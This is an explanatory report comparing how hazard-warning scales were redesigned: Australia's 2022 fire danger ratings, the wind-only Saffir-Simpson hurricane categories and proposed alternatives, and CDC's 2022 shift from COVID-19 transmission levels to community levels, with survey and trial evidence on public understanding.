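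The ratings were least reliable on the worst days. Hollis and colleagues cite 1995 research which found that forecasts could be expected to vary by at least one level, and older work suggesting that the uncertainty grew with the danger. Much of this is because the index is calculated with an exponential formula. If the wind is 10 km/h stronger or weaker than forecast, an index of 10 becomes about 13 or 8, while an index of 109 becomes 138 or 86, and 86 is in a lower level. The old system also often predicted house losses poorly.

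These faults were hard to correct because McArthur's equations had a fixed structure. After 2009, researchers studied the link between weather and house losses, but their results did not change the ratings. The levels also lacked standard definitions, so a fire chief who thought a Severe day had felt more like an Extreme one had no agreed test for whether the forecast was wrong.

### A forecast that people read as a likelihood

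Australia's fire danger ratings describe how dangerous a fire would be if one started, but most Australians misunderstood them. In September 2018, the research firm Metrix surveyed 5,430 people online for the redesign, weighting the answers to match the population by age and gender. When shown the system, 93% recognised it, but 61% misunderstood its purpose. The most common mistake, made by 52% of the whole sample, was thinking the rating predicted how likely a fire was.

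On a hot, windy day with no lightning, there may be no fire unless somebody uses an angle grinder near dry grass, but that one fire could destroy a town. People understandably confuse the likelihood of a fire with the danger it would pose, since the two often rise together because dry fuel increases both.

Someone who reads Catastrophic as a prediction of fire may think the forecast has failed when none starts, and take the next one less seriously. In 48 focus groups with 340 people, more than half the participants thought the highest rating meant a fire was already burning. People who believe that may look for smoke before they leave, and by then the road may be unsafe. Australia has separate warnings for fires that have started, as Hindustan Times' *Wildfires* explains, but participants often confused these with the ratings.

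Only 34% of those surveyed had ever taken action because of a rating. This figure alone isn't strong evidence of failure, because the sample covered the whole country and someone in a city flat may never have needed to act. The answers about what to do are more worrying:

| Rating in force in 2018 | Share who knew the right protective action |
|---|---|
| Low–Moderate to High | 56% |
| Very High to Severe | 24% |
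| Extreme | 33% |
| Catastrophic or Code Red | 72% |

People did worst in the middle of the scale, where preparation would have been most useful. The focus groups suggest this was partly because people took Severe and Extreme to mean the same thing and saw little difference between High and Very High. Some signs used blue for High, but people associated blue with floods or with less danger than green. Participants merged levels when they couldn't think of a different action for each, and almost all the groups that started with five or six levels ended up with three or four. Reviewers had made much the same criticism of WHO's pandemic phases.

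A second survey tested possible designs on 5,408 people in 2019. Most preferred a semicircle in green, yellow, orange and red, with levels called Low, Moderate, High and Extreme. Agencies adopted the shape and colours but dropped Low. They kept Catastrophic as the top level, although 65% of participants had chosen Extreme as a suitable name for it and only 50% had chosen Catastrophic. Some participants found "catastrophic" too long to read from a moving car and too difficult for people with limited English. However, the old top level was the one at which most people already knew what to do, which favoured keeping its name.

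### How the 2022 system works

The Australian Fire Danger Rating System replaced McArthur's indices on 1 September 2022. It calculates how a fire would behave in the vegetation present, rather than using an improved version of his formula.

The calculation starts from the Bureau of Meteorology's forecast on a grid of squares 1.5 km wide. Each square has one of eight broad fuel types: forest, grassland, savanna, spinifex (a desert grass that grows in clumps), shrubland, mallee-heath, buttongrass moorland and pine plantation. The system also uses local information about the fuel, such as the time since the last fire. A model for that fuel type then predicts how fast a fire would spread. For most types, the next step is to work out fireline intensity, the heat released each second along a metre of the fire's front:

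intensity (kW/m) = heat per kg of fuel (kJ/kg) × fuel burned (kg/m²) × speed of the front (m/s)

Burning vegetation gives off roughly 18,600 kJ/kg. If a fire moves through a forest at 0.5 m/s and burns 1.5 kg of fuel per square metre, its intensity is about 14,000 kW/m. In a forest with 0.5 kg of fuel per square metre, a fire moving at the same speed would have a third of that intensity. Both forests would have had the same score on the same day under the old index, the FFDI, because it does not include the amount of fuel.

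The system converts the intensity to a Fire Behaviour Index, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit. The intensity needed to reach a given index value differs between fuel types, so that the same value warrants a similar response in each. In mallee-heath and spinifex, the system relies on other outputs, such as the probability that a fire will spread at all. *The Future of Forecasting Fire Danger* (Hollis and Mathews, 2022) explains what each step means in forest. The table adds the public rating and a shortened version of its message.

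| Fire Behaviour Index | What it represents in forest | Public rating | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Fires are unlikely to spread | No rating | None |
| 6–12 | Typical conditions for planned burning | No rating | None |
| 12–24 | Too dangerous for most planned burning, but crews can attack most fires successfully | Moderate | Plan and prepare |
| 24–50 | Crews turn increasingly to defensive tactics | High | Be ready to act |
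| 50–100 | Houses, and possibly lives, are increasingly likely to be lost | Extreme | Act now to protect life and property |
| 100 and above | Conditions that have caused major losses of life and houses in the past | Catastrophic | Leave areas at risk of bushfire |

The new levels correct the vagueness of the old ones, because an expert can inspect a fire and judge whether it behaved like a High or an Extreme one. Fire crews still have six categories, but the public sees only the four that come with a message.

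The new scale is easy to confuse with the old one, however. Its cut points of 12, 24, 50 and 100 also appear in the old scale, where they apply to a different index. Some rating names have also moved to different cut points. High, for example, used to begin at 12 and now begins at 24. Some rules still use the old index. South Australia's grain harvesting code still has farmers stop when McArthur's grassland index exceeds 35, according to *Fire danger season* (Viergever, 2026).

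A single rating for a district also hides local differences. In the prototype, a district's rating was the 90th percentile of the highest values across its grid squares, so up to a tenth of the area could be in greater danger than the rating showed. A town beside a small patch of very dry forest could be in that tenth.

The index does not account for some dangers, including an unstable atmosphere and changes in wind direction. Forecasters issue separate "red flag" warnings for these, but the warnings do not alter the rating, so a family that checks only the colour on the sign will miss them. On Black Saturday, a wind change turned the long sides of the fires into new fronts.

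### The live trial

Fire agencies tested a prototype between October 2017 and March 2018. Seventy-one participants sent in 265 reports on fires and planned burns, describing how each behaved, how crews responded and what damage it did. The researchers added 72 case studies so that the trial would include more serious fires. Experts placed each fire in a category, and the researchers compared these categories with the forecasts from the prototype and the old indices.

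Grootemaat, Matthews and colleagues report in *Live trial performance of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System* that the prototype was right for 56% of 336 fires, compared with 43% for the old indices. When the prototype was wrong, its rating was more often too high than too low. It was also useful in vegetation such as spinifex and shrubland, for which McArthur had no model.

The improvement is probably real, but the comparison favoured the prototype. The experts judged the fires by the new system's definitions, which McArthur had not designed his indices to match. A simple percentage also counts an error of one category the same as an error of three. The prototype still put 44% of fires in the wrong category, which is a lot for a system whose top two levels are used to tell people to act at once or leave. The trial is weak evidence of the accuracy of the current public ratings, because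 agencies changed the system before the launch and the public ratings have fewer levels than the prototype.

New South Wales then ran an operational trial from September 2021 to January 2022. *Lessons from NSW RFS trial of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System* describes how agencies tried using the Fire Behaviour Index to make decisions such as suspending fire permits, advising farmers to stop harvesting and declaring a Total Fire Ban. The agencies had based these decisions on thresholds in the old indices, so they needed to find new thresholds.

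### The seasons since launch

The first season was a weak test of the new system. IAWF, an international association for people who work on wildfire, describes heavy spring rain and serious flooding in many regions. Victoria declared only four days of Total Fire Ban in 2022–23, according to the Victorian Government's *Statewide overview*.

The summer of 2025–26 was much harder. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Submission to the Legislative Council Environment and Planning Committee* (2026) counts 24 days with fire weather warnings in Victoria between 1 October and 19 February. The average for October to February over the previous ten seasons was 5.8.

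That fourfold increase does not show that the new system produces more warnings. Seven of the ten earlier seasons were rated under the old indices and three under the new, so the average combines two different measures. The weather was also unusual, with severe rain shortages in western Victoria over the previous two years. Separating the effects of the weather and the redesign would require running both systems on the same weather. Sauvage and Fox-Hughes did part of this in *Australian Fire Danger Rating System Research Prototype* by reconstructing 19 years of ratings, but they used the prototype, not the system that agencies launched. Without a similar study of the current system, nobody can say with confidence how the redesign changed the frequency of each level.

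Forecast fire danger ratings can change substantially within a week, as they did before 9 January 2026, the worst day of that summer. On 3 January the Bureau forecast Extreme danger for four Victorian districts: the Mallee, North East, Northern Country and Wimmera. By the evening of 8 January, four districts were rated Catastrophic and the rest of the state Extreme (McColl-Gausden, Pickering and Parkins 2026, *My home is in a district facing extreme or catastrophic fire danger*). Two of the Catastrophic districts, the South West and North Central, had not been on the earlier list, so their ratings had risen by at least two levels. Residents who looked only at the first forecast would have underestimated the danger, although the Bureau had already warned of very hot weather and high fire danger across the state's north and west.

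Fires that summer burned more than 440,000 hectares, destroyed 451 homes and killed one person, according to Castlemaine Mail's *Bushfire Inquiry tabled at parliament* (2026). About the same area burned on Black Saturday, when 173 people died. The ratings alone don't explain the lower death toll. The fires burned in different places and destroyed far fewer homes, and Victoria had improved its emergency warnings since 2009. Michael Galea, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry into the fires, said agencies and communities had been well prepared overall. Early ratings may have contributed to that, but it's impossible to tell from the death toll how much.

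Most complaints about over-rating come from people who burn land on purpose. The Kija Rangers, an Aboriginal group in Western Australia's Kimberley region, wrote in their review of 2023 that the system had stopped them from burning one-year-old grass at the right time. Rangers burn young grass early in the dry season to break up the fuel before large fires can start, so a rating that is too high can increase the danger later in the year. This is one group's complaint, but it is consistent with the prototype's tendency to rate fires too high. Some Indigenous communities and pastoralists in the focus groups had wanted to keep five or six levels, partly to accommodate cultural burning.

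Better information about the grass could help. Western Australia has been training a network of observers to report how much grass there is and how much has dried out, according to Farm Weekly's *New tool for bushfire management groups*. The new system can use a better grass map in any model that uses grass data, whereas under McArthur's system it would have made little difference outside grassland.

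Agencies have revised the system several times. The Bureau of Meteorology released a major update in September 2023, mainly to give forecasters more functions and make the service more reliable. In 2024 and 2025 it worked with fire agencies on further improvements, including updates to the models. Model updates could change how often a district reaches each level even though the public cut points stay the same, which is another reason to be careful when comparing seasons.

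There is much less evidence about whether the public understands the new ratings. After the 2019–20 fires, a national Royal Commission recommended that states and territories teach people what each level means and what to do. The Bureau's progress report on that recommendation lists a technical guide and courses for professionals, which do not address the public's misunderstanding. The project's work for the public also included a guide for young children and translations into several languages, according to *The Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, a presentation by the project team. This work does not show whether people understand the ratings, and a new survey repeating the 2018 question about the rating's meaning would be better evidence.

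Officials still explain during fire emergencies that the rating describes what to expect when a fire starts. On 8 January 2026, crews in Victoria were already fighting several fires, and the worst day was still to come. Jason Heffernan, chief of the state's Country Fire Authority, told reporters that Catastrophic meant the most dangerous conditions to expect "when a fire starts, takes hold and spreads" (Trask, 2026, *Australia heatwave stokes risk of catastrophic bushfires*).

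Fire agencies may eventually publish the likelihood of a fire starting as well. In December 2024 they began building trial versions of separate indices for ignition, suppression and impact, according to *AFDRS background* by AFAC, the national council of fire and emergency services. The ignition index would estimate the chance that a fire starts, for use by fire managers. Half of the people surveyed in 2018 thought the roadside sign already showed that chance.

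## Hurricane categories and the hazards they leave out

The US National Hurricane Center simplified its hurricane scale in 2010 by removing air pressure and storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore, from the definitions of the five categories. The categories now consistently measure only wind speed. Many people still treat them as a measure of a storm's overall danger, even though water kills far more people than wind.

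### The five categories

Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, a former director of the National Hurricane Center, developed the scale in the early 1970s. A hurricane's category depends on its highest one-minute average wind at a height of 10 m. The table's wind speeds and damage descriptions come from the Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*. The discarded ranges for pressure and surge come from an older table by NOAA, the Center's parent agency.

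| Category | Sustained wind, mph | Wind damage | Old range for central pressure, millibars | Old range for surge, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | Some | Above 980 | 1.0–1.7 |
| 2 | 96–110 | Extensive | 965–979 | 1.8–2.6 |
| 3 | 111–129 | Devastating | 945–964 | 2.7–3.8 |
| 4 | 130–156 | Catastrophic | 920–944 | 3.9–5.6 |
| 5 | 157 or more | Catastrophic | Below 920 | Above 5.6 |

Damage rises much faster than the category number. In the older NOAA table, the median damage from a US hurricane, adjusted to make different years comparable, is $24 million for Category 1 and $5.9 billion for Category 5. That is a 247-fold increase over four steps, or an average of about fourfold per step.

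A category describes the strongest wind anywhere in the storm, so most people in its path experience weaker winds. Hurricane Wilma reached south-west Florida in 2005 as a Category 3 and crossed the peninsula in four hours, but most communities around Miami had only Category 1 or 2 winds.

### Why pressure and surge came out

Forecasters originally used central pressure as a substitute for wind speed. The National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021) explains that aircraft did not routinely provide accurate wind measurements until 1990. Once they did, forecasters no longer needed to rely on pressure as a substitute.

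Surge was a harder problem because it depends on more than wind speed. A larger storm pushes more water, and surge also depends on the storm's forward speed, the angle at which it meets the coast and the depth of the water near the shore. The same hurricane would produce a much greater surge on Florida's Gulf coast than on its Atlantic coast.

Two hurricanes had shown how misleading the old surge ranges could be. Charley struck Florida in 2004 as a Category 4, but its hurricane-force winds extended at most 25 miles from the centre and its surge reached only about 7 feet (2.1 m), which was in the old range for Category 2. Ike struck Texas in 2008 as a Category 2, with hurricane-force winds up to 125 miles from the centre and a surge of about 20 feet (6.1 m), which was in the old range for Category 5.

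Adjusting the cut points could not have fixed this, because any fixed link between wind and surge will be wrong for some storms and coastlines. Removing surge from the scale eliminated false surge estimates for storms like Ike but did not provide correct ones. When the Center consulted the public on the change, many people asked for a separate surge scale.

### What kills people in hurricanes

The next table shows the causes of direct deaths in the United States. Direct deaths are those caused by the storm's own forces, so a death from generator fumes during a power cut, for example, is not counted. The earlier figures come from a 2014 study by Edward Rappaport, and the later ones are the Center's, published by the American Meteorological Society.

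| Cause | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
| Accidents at sea | 6% | 3% |
| Tornadoes | 3% | 2% |

The later column covers 442 deaths, according to FOX Weather's *Most deaths during hurricanes caused by flooding from rainfall, study finds*. With 2023 included, the Center's total is 455 direct deaths, and Brennan, Pope and Brown's *Recent Trends in U.S. Tropical Cyclone Fatalities* also reports 415 indirect ones. Even if wind had caused all 13 of the added deaths, it would still account for under 15% of direct deaths in the longer period.

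The shares for surge and rain are much less stable, because a single storm can dominate a decade. Hurricane Ian in 2022 caused 41 of the 50 surge deaths since 2013, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. Without it, surge would have killed nine people in ten years. The earlier period includes Katrina, whose surge broke the levees around New Orleans in 2005. These figures therefore do not establish that rain has permanently replaced surge as the main cause of death. A newer dataset, *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, covers 1963 to 2024 and attributes 36% of deaths to rain flooding and 33% to surge. About 80% of all the deaths involved water.

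### The debate over a Category 6

Category 5 has no upper limit, so storms with winds of 160 mph and 200 mph get the same rating. In *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale*, Wehner and Kossin (2024) examined a hypothetical Category 6 that would begin at 192 mph (86 m/s). The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of wind speed, so it is about 50% greater at 192 mph than at 157 mph, where Category 5 begins.

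Between 1980 and 2021, 197 storms worldwide reached Category 5. Five of them passed 192 mph, all in the last nine years of that period: Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015), Meranti (2016), Goni (2020) and Surigae (2021). Older records list eight western Pacific storms above that speed between 1955 and 1966, but the methods forecasters used there before 1973 overestimated wind speeds. After a correction for this, none of the eight exceeds 192 mph, so the claim that the recent group is unprecedented depends on the correction.

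Wehner and Kossin also calculated potential intensity, the strongest wind that sea and air temperatures could theoretically support. The chance that it exceeded 192 mph at a given point in the tropical ocean was 2.6 times as high in the second half of 1979–2019 as in the first. They estimate that warming of 2 °C above pre-industrial levels would raise this risk by about half near the Philippines and double it in the Gulf of Mexico. These estimates describe what the ocean and atmosphere would allow, and most storms never reach their potential intensity.

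Their third piece of evidence comes from climate models detailed enough to produce Category 5 storms:

| Model | Category 6 storms in the recent climate | In a warmer climate |
|---|---|---|
| fvCAM5 | None | 2% chance a year at 1.5 °C of warming, 7% at 2 °C, 10% at 3 °C |
| MRI-AGCM3.2 | One in 25 years | About a 50% chance a year at 2.75 °C |
| HiFLOR | About a 25% chance a year | Twice the present chance at 1.6 °C, four times at 2 °C |

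All three models project more of these storms, but the projected numbers differ greatly. At 2 °C of warming, fvCAM5 projects about one every 14 years and HiFLOR roughly one a year. Wehner and Kossin warn against taking the projections too literally. The models are too coarse to reproduce the wall of cloud around a storm's eye, where the winds are strongest, and they usually make the most intense storms too weak.

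There is good physical evidence that extreme winds are becoming more likely, but it doesn't show that the public needs a new category. Wehner and Kossin write that their results are "not meant to propose changes to this scale". They wanted to raise awareness that the wind risk from Category 5 storms has grown, and they wanted detailed social research before anyone changed the warnings.

The main argument for stopping at five categories comes from the Center's definitions. Categories 4 and 5 both have the heading "Catastrophic damage will occur". In Category 5, winds destroy a high percentage of framed houses and leave most of the area uninhabitable for weeks or months. A sixth category could hardly describe anything worse for a homeowner, and it would draw more attention to wind when most deaths come from water. Australia's fire agencies had a better reason to add a top level in 2009 because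 they attached specific advice to it, whereas nobody has proposed anything people should do in a Category 6 hurricane but not in a Category 5.

One reply to this argument is that some strong buildings might survive winds of 160 mph but not 200 mph. According to Wehner and Kossin, the scale's designers set no upper limit on Category 5 because they thought that wind, surge and rain together would flatten any building in such a storm, but the category now covers wind alone. The difference between 160 and 200 mph matters to an engineer designing a shelter, but the engineer can use the wind speed itself.

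A Category 6 would also have changed few American warnings. Only one of the five storms, Patricia, was in the eastern Pacific or the Atlantic, the two areas the Center covers, and it had weakened to Category 4 by the time it reached the Mexican coast.

### Pressure, energy and a scale for three hazards

Some researchers would replace the wind categories with a measure that captures more of the storm, the simplest being minimum central pressure. A hurricane's winds depend on how steeply the pressure falls towards the centre. If the same fall is spread over a greater distance, the winds are weaker but cover a larger area. Pressure therefore reflects both strength and size. Ike had a central pressure of about 950 millibars at its Texas landfall, which would have made it a Category 3 by the old pressure ranges, one level above its wind category. But pressure doesn't account for the coastline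 or show how much rain will fall.

Integrated kinetic energy, which Mark Powell and Timothy Reinhold proposed in 2007, measures size more directly. It adds up the energy of the moving air across the storm:

energy = sum of ½ × air density × (wind speed)² × volume of air

Ike and Charley show why total wind energy ranks storms differently from peak wind. Ike's hurricane-force winds reached up to five times as far from the centre, so they could cover up to 25 times the area. If the winds within Charley's smaller area were on average 1.5 times as fast, each cubic metre of its air would contain 2.25 times as much energy, but Ike's total would still be about 11 times as large. This calculation is rough because real storms aren't circular, but the difference is too large for a better wind map to reverse. A storm with a high total can push a lot of water, but the total doesn't show how deep the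 water will be in a particular town, and it leaves out rain.

Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues (2021), in *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones*, proposed the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which includes all three hazards. It grades wind, surge and rain separately, using the existing cut points for wind. A surge enters Category 1 at 0.75 m and Category 5 at 4 m, and rain enters Category 5 at 750 mm. Three rules then combine the grades into a final category for each place:

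- The final category is never lower than the highest of the three grades.
- If two hazards share a grade of 3 or more and the other hazard is lower, the final category is one above the shared grade.
- The final category is 6 if at least two hazards have grade 5, or if one has grade 5 and the others have grade 4.

Ike's grades were 2 for wind, 5 for surge and 3 for rain. The first rule makes it at least a Category 5, and it doesn't meet either condition for Category 6, so it stays at 5. The old scale's surge range, the pressure range and the new scale all put Ike above its official category:

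| Method | Ike's category |
|---|---|
| Wind, the official method | 2 |
| Central pressure, old ranges | 3 |
| Surge, old ranges | 5 |
| Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale | 5 |

Bloemendaal and colleagues convert the rules into points for use in software. Florence, which hit North Carolina in 2018, had grades of 1 for wind, 4 for surge and 5 for rain, worth 0.5, 20 and 40 points. They print the total as 65.5, but it should be 60.5. The rules make Florence a Category 5 either way, while on the official scale it was a Category 1.

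In a test on 90 landfalls between 1996 and 2018, the new scale raised the category of 63 and left 27 unchanged. It placed 14 storms in Category 5 or 6, only two of which had been Category 5 by wind at the same place. The new scale therefore accounts for floods that the old one missed, but it also puts far more storms in the top categories. If forecasters used Category 5 several times as often, people might take it less seriously.

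The final category also depends on where it is calculated. Hurricane Sandy (2012) was one of the costliest US storms, but it is rated only Category 2 because the calculation uses conditions within 100 km of its landfall. Most of the damage was about 150 km further north, around New York City, where a surge of more than 4 m would have made it a Category 5. This is a good argument for applying the scale town by town, as its designers intend. The scale doesn't yet account for hazards that make each other worse, such as a high surge that stops a swollen river from draining into the sea.

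The National Hurricane Center (2012) had already rejected combined scales, objecting that they "tell users nothing about which hazard(s) are threatening them" and give no guidance on how to respond. Ike and Tropical Storm Allison, which flooded Texas in 2001, are both Category 5 on the new scale. Ike's danger came mainly from the sea and Allison's from rain, so a household beside an inland creek might have been safe from Ike but not from Allison. The new scale partly meets the Center's objection because forecasters can publish the three grades as well as the final category, but it is then less clear what the final category adds.

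### Whether people follow the category

Surveys suggest that many people decide whether to evacuate mainly by the storm's category. Cassie O'Connor, who was studying evacuations after hurricanes Helene and Milton, told WUSF (2025) that many residents take lower-category storms less seriously and overlook flooding and surge. Hurricane Sally, a Category 2 storm, brought about 30 inches of rain to the Gulf Coast in 2020. In a survey afterward, several people said they usually left only for a Category 3 or higher, and many said the rain had surprised them.

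Such surveys cannot show whether the category causes people to stay, since people who stay for other reasons, such as money or pets, may mention the category afterwards. In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) tested this with 4,000 residents of US coastal states. Each person read warnings about ten invented hurricanes that gave the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half also saw the official wind category, while the other half saw the new scale's final category and a grade for each hazard. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the categories and grades.

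| Result | Official category | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correctly identified, out of ten storms | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate, four storms rated at least two categories higher on the new scale | 4.1 out of 5 | 4.3 out of 5 |
| Intention to evacuate, two storms rated the same on both scales | 3.1 out of 5 | 2.7 out of 5 |

The new scale helped people recognise the main danger, but both groups scored poorly, partly because the marking accepted only one answer even when two hazards were equally serious. The scale had a small and mixed effect on people's intention to evacuate, raising it by 0.2 points for the storms with dangerous flooding but lowering it by 0.4 points for the two storms whose category stayed the same.

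The drop is worrying because one of those storms was a Category 3 with an 8-foot surge, slightly higher than Charley's. That surge was a 2 on the new scale. Mol and colleagues suggest that the low number made "8 feet", which sounded dangerous on its own, seem harmless. Fewer evacuations can be reasonable, since someone on high ground in a sturdy house may be safer at home, but the same grade could persuade someone on a low-lying street to stay.

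The experiment also provides the clearest evidence that people anchor on the category, meaning they give it too much weight compared with other information. Mol and colleagues estimated how much people's intention to leave changed when one hazard rose by one grade and the others stayed the same. The next table shows these estimates. They have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes matter.

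| Hazard raised by one grade | Group shown the official category | Group shown the new scale |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Rain | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Surge | −0.02 | 0.08 |

People shown the official category responded strongly to wind and hardly at all to surge, although every warning stated the surge height. Those shown a separate grade for each hazard responded roughly twice as strongly to rain, and almost as strongly to rain as to wind. Surge still had the smallest effect, even though it was the leading cause of hurricane deaths from 1963 to 2012. These estimates are less precise than the number of participants suggests, because they depend on only ten combinations of wind, rain and surge.

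Mol and colleagues' conclusion that people make better decisions with the new scale goes too far for evacuation, given the drop for the two unchanged storms. Participants also reported what they would do in an invented storm, whereas a real evacuation can mean lost wages and a hotel bill. Several members of the team had helped design the new scale, but the team reduced the scope for bias by having the journal approve their hypotheses and methods before they collected the data, and they reported the result that went against their prediction.

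### Separate warnings alongside the category

The Center has kept the wind category and built separate forecasts and warnings for the other hazards. In 2012 it was testing a warning solely for life-threatening surge and a detailed map of how deep the flooding could be. The surge warning came into use in 2017. It can be issued even for a Category 1 storm, and the map shows residents whether the water might reach their street. The Center also issues separate rainfall and wind forecasts. For the 2025 season, it added a map of rip current risk for when a tropical storm or hurricane is active, since swells from a distant storm can drown swimmers on a sunny beach.

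In March 2026, the National Hurricane Center still defined its five hurricane categories by wind speed alone, and noted that the scale does not account for storm surge, flooding from rain or tornadoes.

Storm surge killed few people in the years after 2017, except during Ian, even though more Category 4 and 5 hurricanes struck the United States from 2017 to 2023 than in the previous 54 years. The surge warnings may have helped, but the number of deaths also depends on where storms hit the coast, and a high wind category doesn't guarantee a high surge.

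The experiment raises doubts about the Center's approach, because people who saw a wind category beside a surge height paid almost no attention to the surge. But the experiment didn't include an official surge warning or an evacuation order, which are both much clearer about what to do than a height in feet. A fairer test would compare the new scale with a combination of the wind category and a surge warning, among people who know whether their homes are in a flood zone.

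## CDC's change of COVID-19 yardstick in 2022

On 25 February 2022, CDC changed what its COVID-19 levels measured. Since September 2020, each US county's level had reflected how much the virus was spreading. The new level depended mainly on how many people the virus was putting in hospital. Unlike the National Hurricane Center, which had only removed measurements from its scale, CDC replaced most of its measurements, and did so during an epidemic. A county's level could therefore fall overnight even if nothing there had changed.

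### The two scales

The old scale used two indicators to set four levels of "community transmission". The cut points below come from CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), the slides in which the agency explained the change.

| Transmission level | New cases per 100,000 people in 7 days | Share of tests positive in 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–9 | Below 5% |
| Moderate | 10–49 | 5–7.9% |
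| Substantial | 50–99 | 8–9.9% |
| High | 100 or more | 10% or more |

If the two indicators gave different levels, CDC used the higher one. From July 2021, CDC advised everyone in areas with substantial or high transmission, vaccinated or not, to wear a mask in indoor public places.

The new scale had three "community levels". The number of cases determined which cut points applied to two hospital indicators, and the community was assigned the higher of the two resulting levels.

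| New cases per 100,000 in 7 days | Hospital indicator | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | New COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 in 7 days | Below 10 | 10–19.9 | 20 or more |
| Fewer than 200 | Share of staffed beds with COVID-19 patients | Below 10% | 10–14.9% | 15% or more |
| 200 or more | New COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 in 7 days | Not possible | Below 10 | 10 or more |
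| 200 or more | Share of staffed beds with COVID-19 patients | Not possible | Below 10% | 10% or more |

CDC's *COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022) gives mask advice for each level. At the high level, everyone should wear a mask indoors in public. At the medium level, people at high risk of severe illness should ask their healthcare provider whether they need one. At the low level, only people with symptoms, a positive test or a known exposure should wear one.

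A county with 150 weekly cases per 100,000 people, 8 admissions per 100,000 and COVID-19 patients in 6% of its beds would be rated high on the old scale, because 150 is above 100. On the new scale it would be rated low, because it has fewer than 200 cases and both hospital figures are below 10.

If the county has 12 admissions, it is medium at 199 cases and high at 200. In a county of 100,000 people, one more case changes the advice from some people talking to a doctor to everyone wearing a mask. CDC had a sensible reason for using cases this way, since 12 admissions are more worrying when many newly infected people may still need a bed. But the rule fails Cox's condition of betweenness, because a county goes straight from low to high if its cases rise from 199 to 200 and its admissions from 9.9 to 10.

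National figures were close to these cut points that month. The totals in CDC's *Your COVID-19 Community Level* (2022) work out to about 255 cases and 18 admissions per 100,000 people in mid-February, and 159 cases and 13 admissions a week later. On these indicators alone, a county with the national rates would have dropped from high to medium on the new scale but stayed high on the old one.

### Why CDC changed the measurements

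CDC had designed the transmission levels in autumn 2020 to hold down infections until vaccines arrived. By early 2022 most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection, and tests and treatments were widely available. The agency now aimed to prevent severe illness and keep hospitals from being overwhelmed, but neither old indicator distinguished mild infections from severe ones. Case counts were also becoming less reliable. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that unreported home tests complicated both case rates and the share of positive tests.

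The old scale also put 97% of counties at its top level at the peak of the Delta wave in September 2021, so it could hardly show which of them needed help most.

CDC wanted indicators that covered the whole country and were updated at least weekly. It rejected deaths as an indicator because they come late and are too few in a small county to give a stable rate. Emergency department visits looked promising, but only 71% of departments reported them. CDC kept cases as a leading indicator and tried cut points of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000.

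CDC then compared each scale with death rates three weeks later. In counties, the correlation was 0.3 for the new levels and 0.2 for the old ones, where 1 is a perfect match. In states, it was 0.7 and 0.5. The new levels therefore predicted deaths better, though a correlation of 0.3 is weak. CDC appears to have used the same historical data to choose the cut points and to test them, which would have favoured the new scale. Most of this testing used a four-level version, which CDC reduced to three levels after users commented.

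### The overnight change and the nurses' objections

CDC applied both the old and new scales to five earlier dates. The new scale would have put fewer counties at the top level on each date, but at the peak of Omicron it would have been hardly better than the old one at distinguishing between counties.

| Date | High transmission, share of counties | High community level, share of counties | Low community level, share of counties |
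|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2021 | 40.5% | 10.6% | 67.3% |
| 30 July 2021, Delta rising | 61.3% | 30.1% | 49.6% |
| 3 September 2021, Delta peak | 97.0% | 79.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 November 2021 | 71.2% | 40.1% | 38.3% |
| 15 January 2022, Omicron peak | 99.6% | 96.5% | 0.2% |

When CDC introduced the new scale, more than 97% of counties had substantial or high transmission, so the old mask advice covered almost the whole country. Under the new scale, mask advice covered 37% of counties, with 28% of the population. But reported cases had fallen 38% in a week. If they had kept falling at that rate, it would have taken about three weeks for the national figure to drop below 50 per 100,000, where the old mask advice ended.

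National Nurses United (2022), the largest US union of registered nurses, asked CDC to restore the old scale. It objected that the low level used to end at 10 cases per 100,000 and could now extend to 200, a twentyfold rise. The 200 figure was a maximum, because a county also needed fewer than 10 admissions to be rated low. CDC estimated that 100 weekly cases went with about 6 to 10 admissions, so a typical county would have left the low level at between 100 and 170 cases, still ten to seventeen times the old limit.

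The union also objected that CDC had shifted the burden onto people at high risk. At the medium level, they were supposed to ask a healthcare provider about masks, but nearly 87 million Americans lived in areas short of primary care. This is a strong objection to the advice for that level but not to the scale, because CDC could have advised high-risk people directly to wear a mask at medium without changing any cut points.

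### How late hospital admissions are

The union's other main complaint was that admissions are a lagging indicator, since people reach hospital long after they catch the virus. In *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023) measured the delays for April 2022 to March 2023 by shifting each indicator backwards and forwards in time until it best matched admissions.

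| Indicator | Timing compared with admissions |
|---|---|
| Share of tests positive | 4 days earlier |
| Share of emergency visits for COVID-19 | 4 days earlier |
| New cases | 1 day earlier |
| Share of hospital beds with COVID-19 patients | 3 days later |
| Share of intensive care beds with COVID-19 patients | 4 days later |
| Deaths, from death certificates | 8 days later |
| Deaths, from state and local counts | 21 days later |

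Cases are a late sign of infection, because people usually get tested after they fall ill. By this measure, switching from cases to admissions added a delay of only about a day. But the figures come from a period when fewer people had laboratory tests and many health departments reported cases weekly, so the difference may have been larger earlier in the pandemic. Scobie and colleagues also couldn't separate the time it takes for someone to become seriously ill from delays in reporting.

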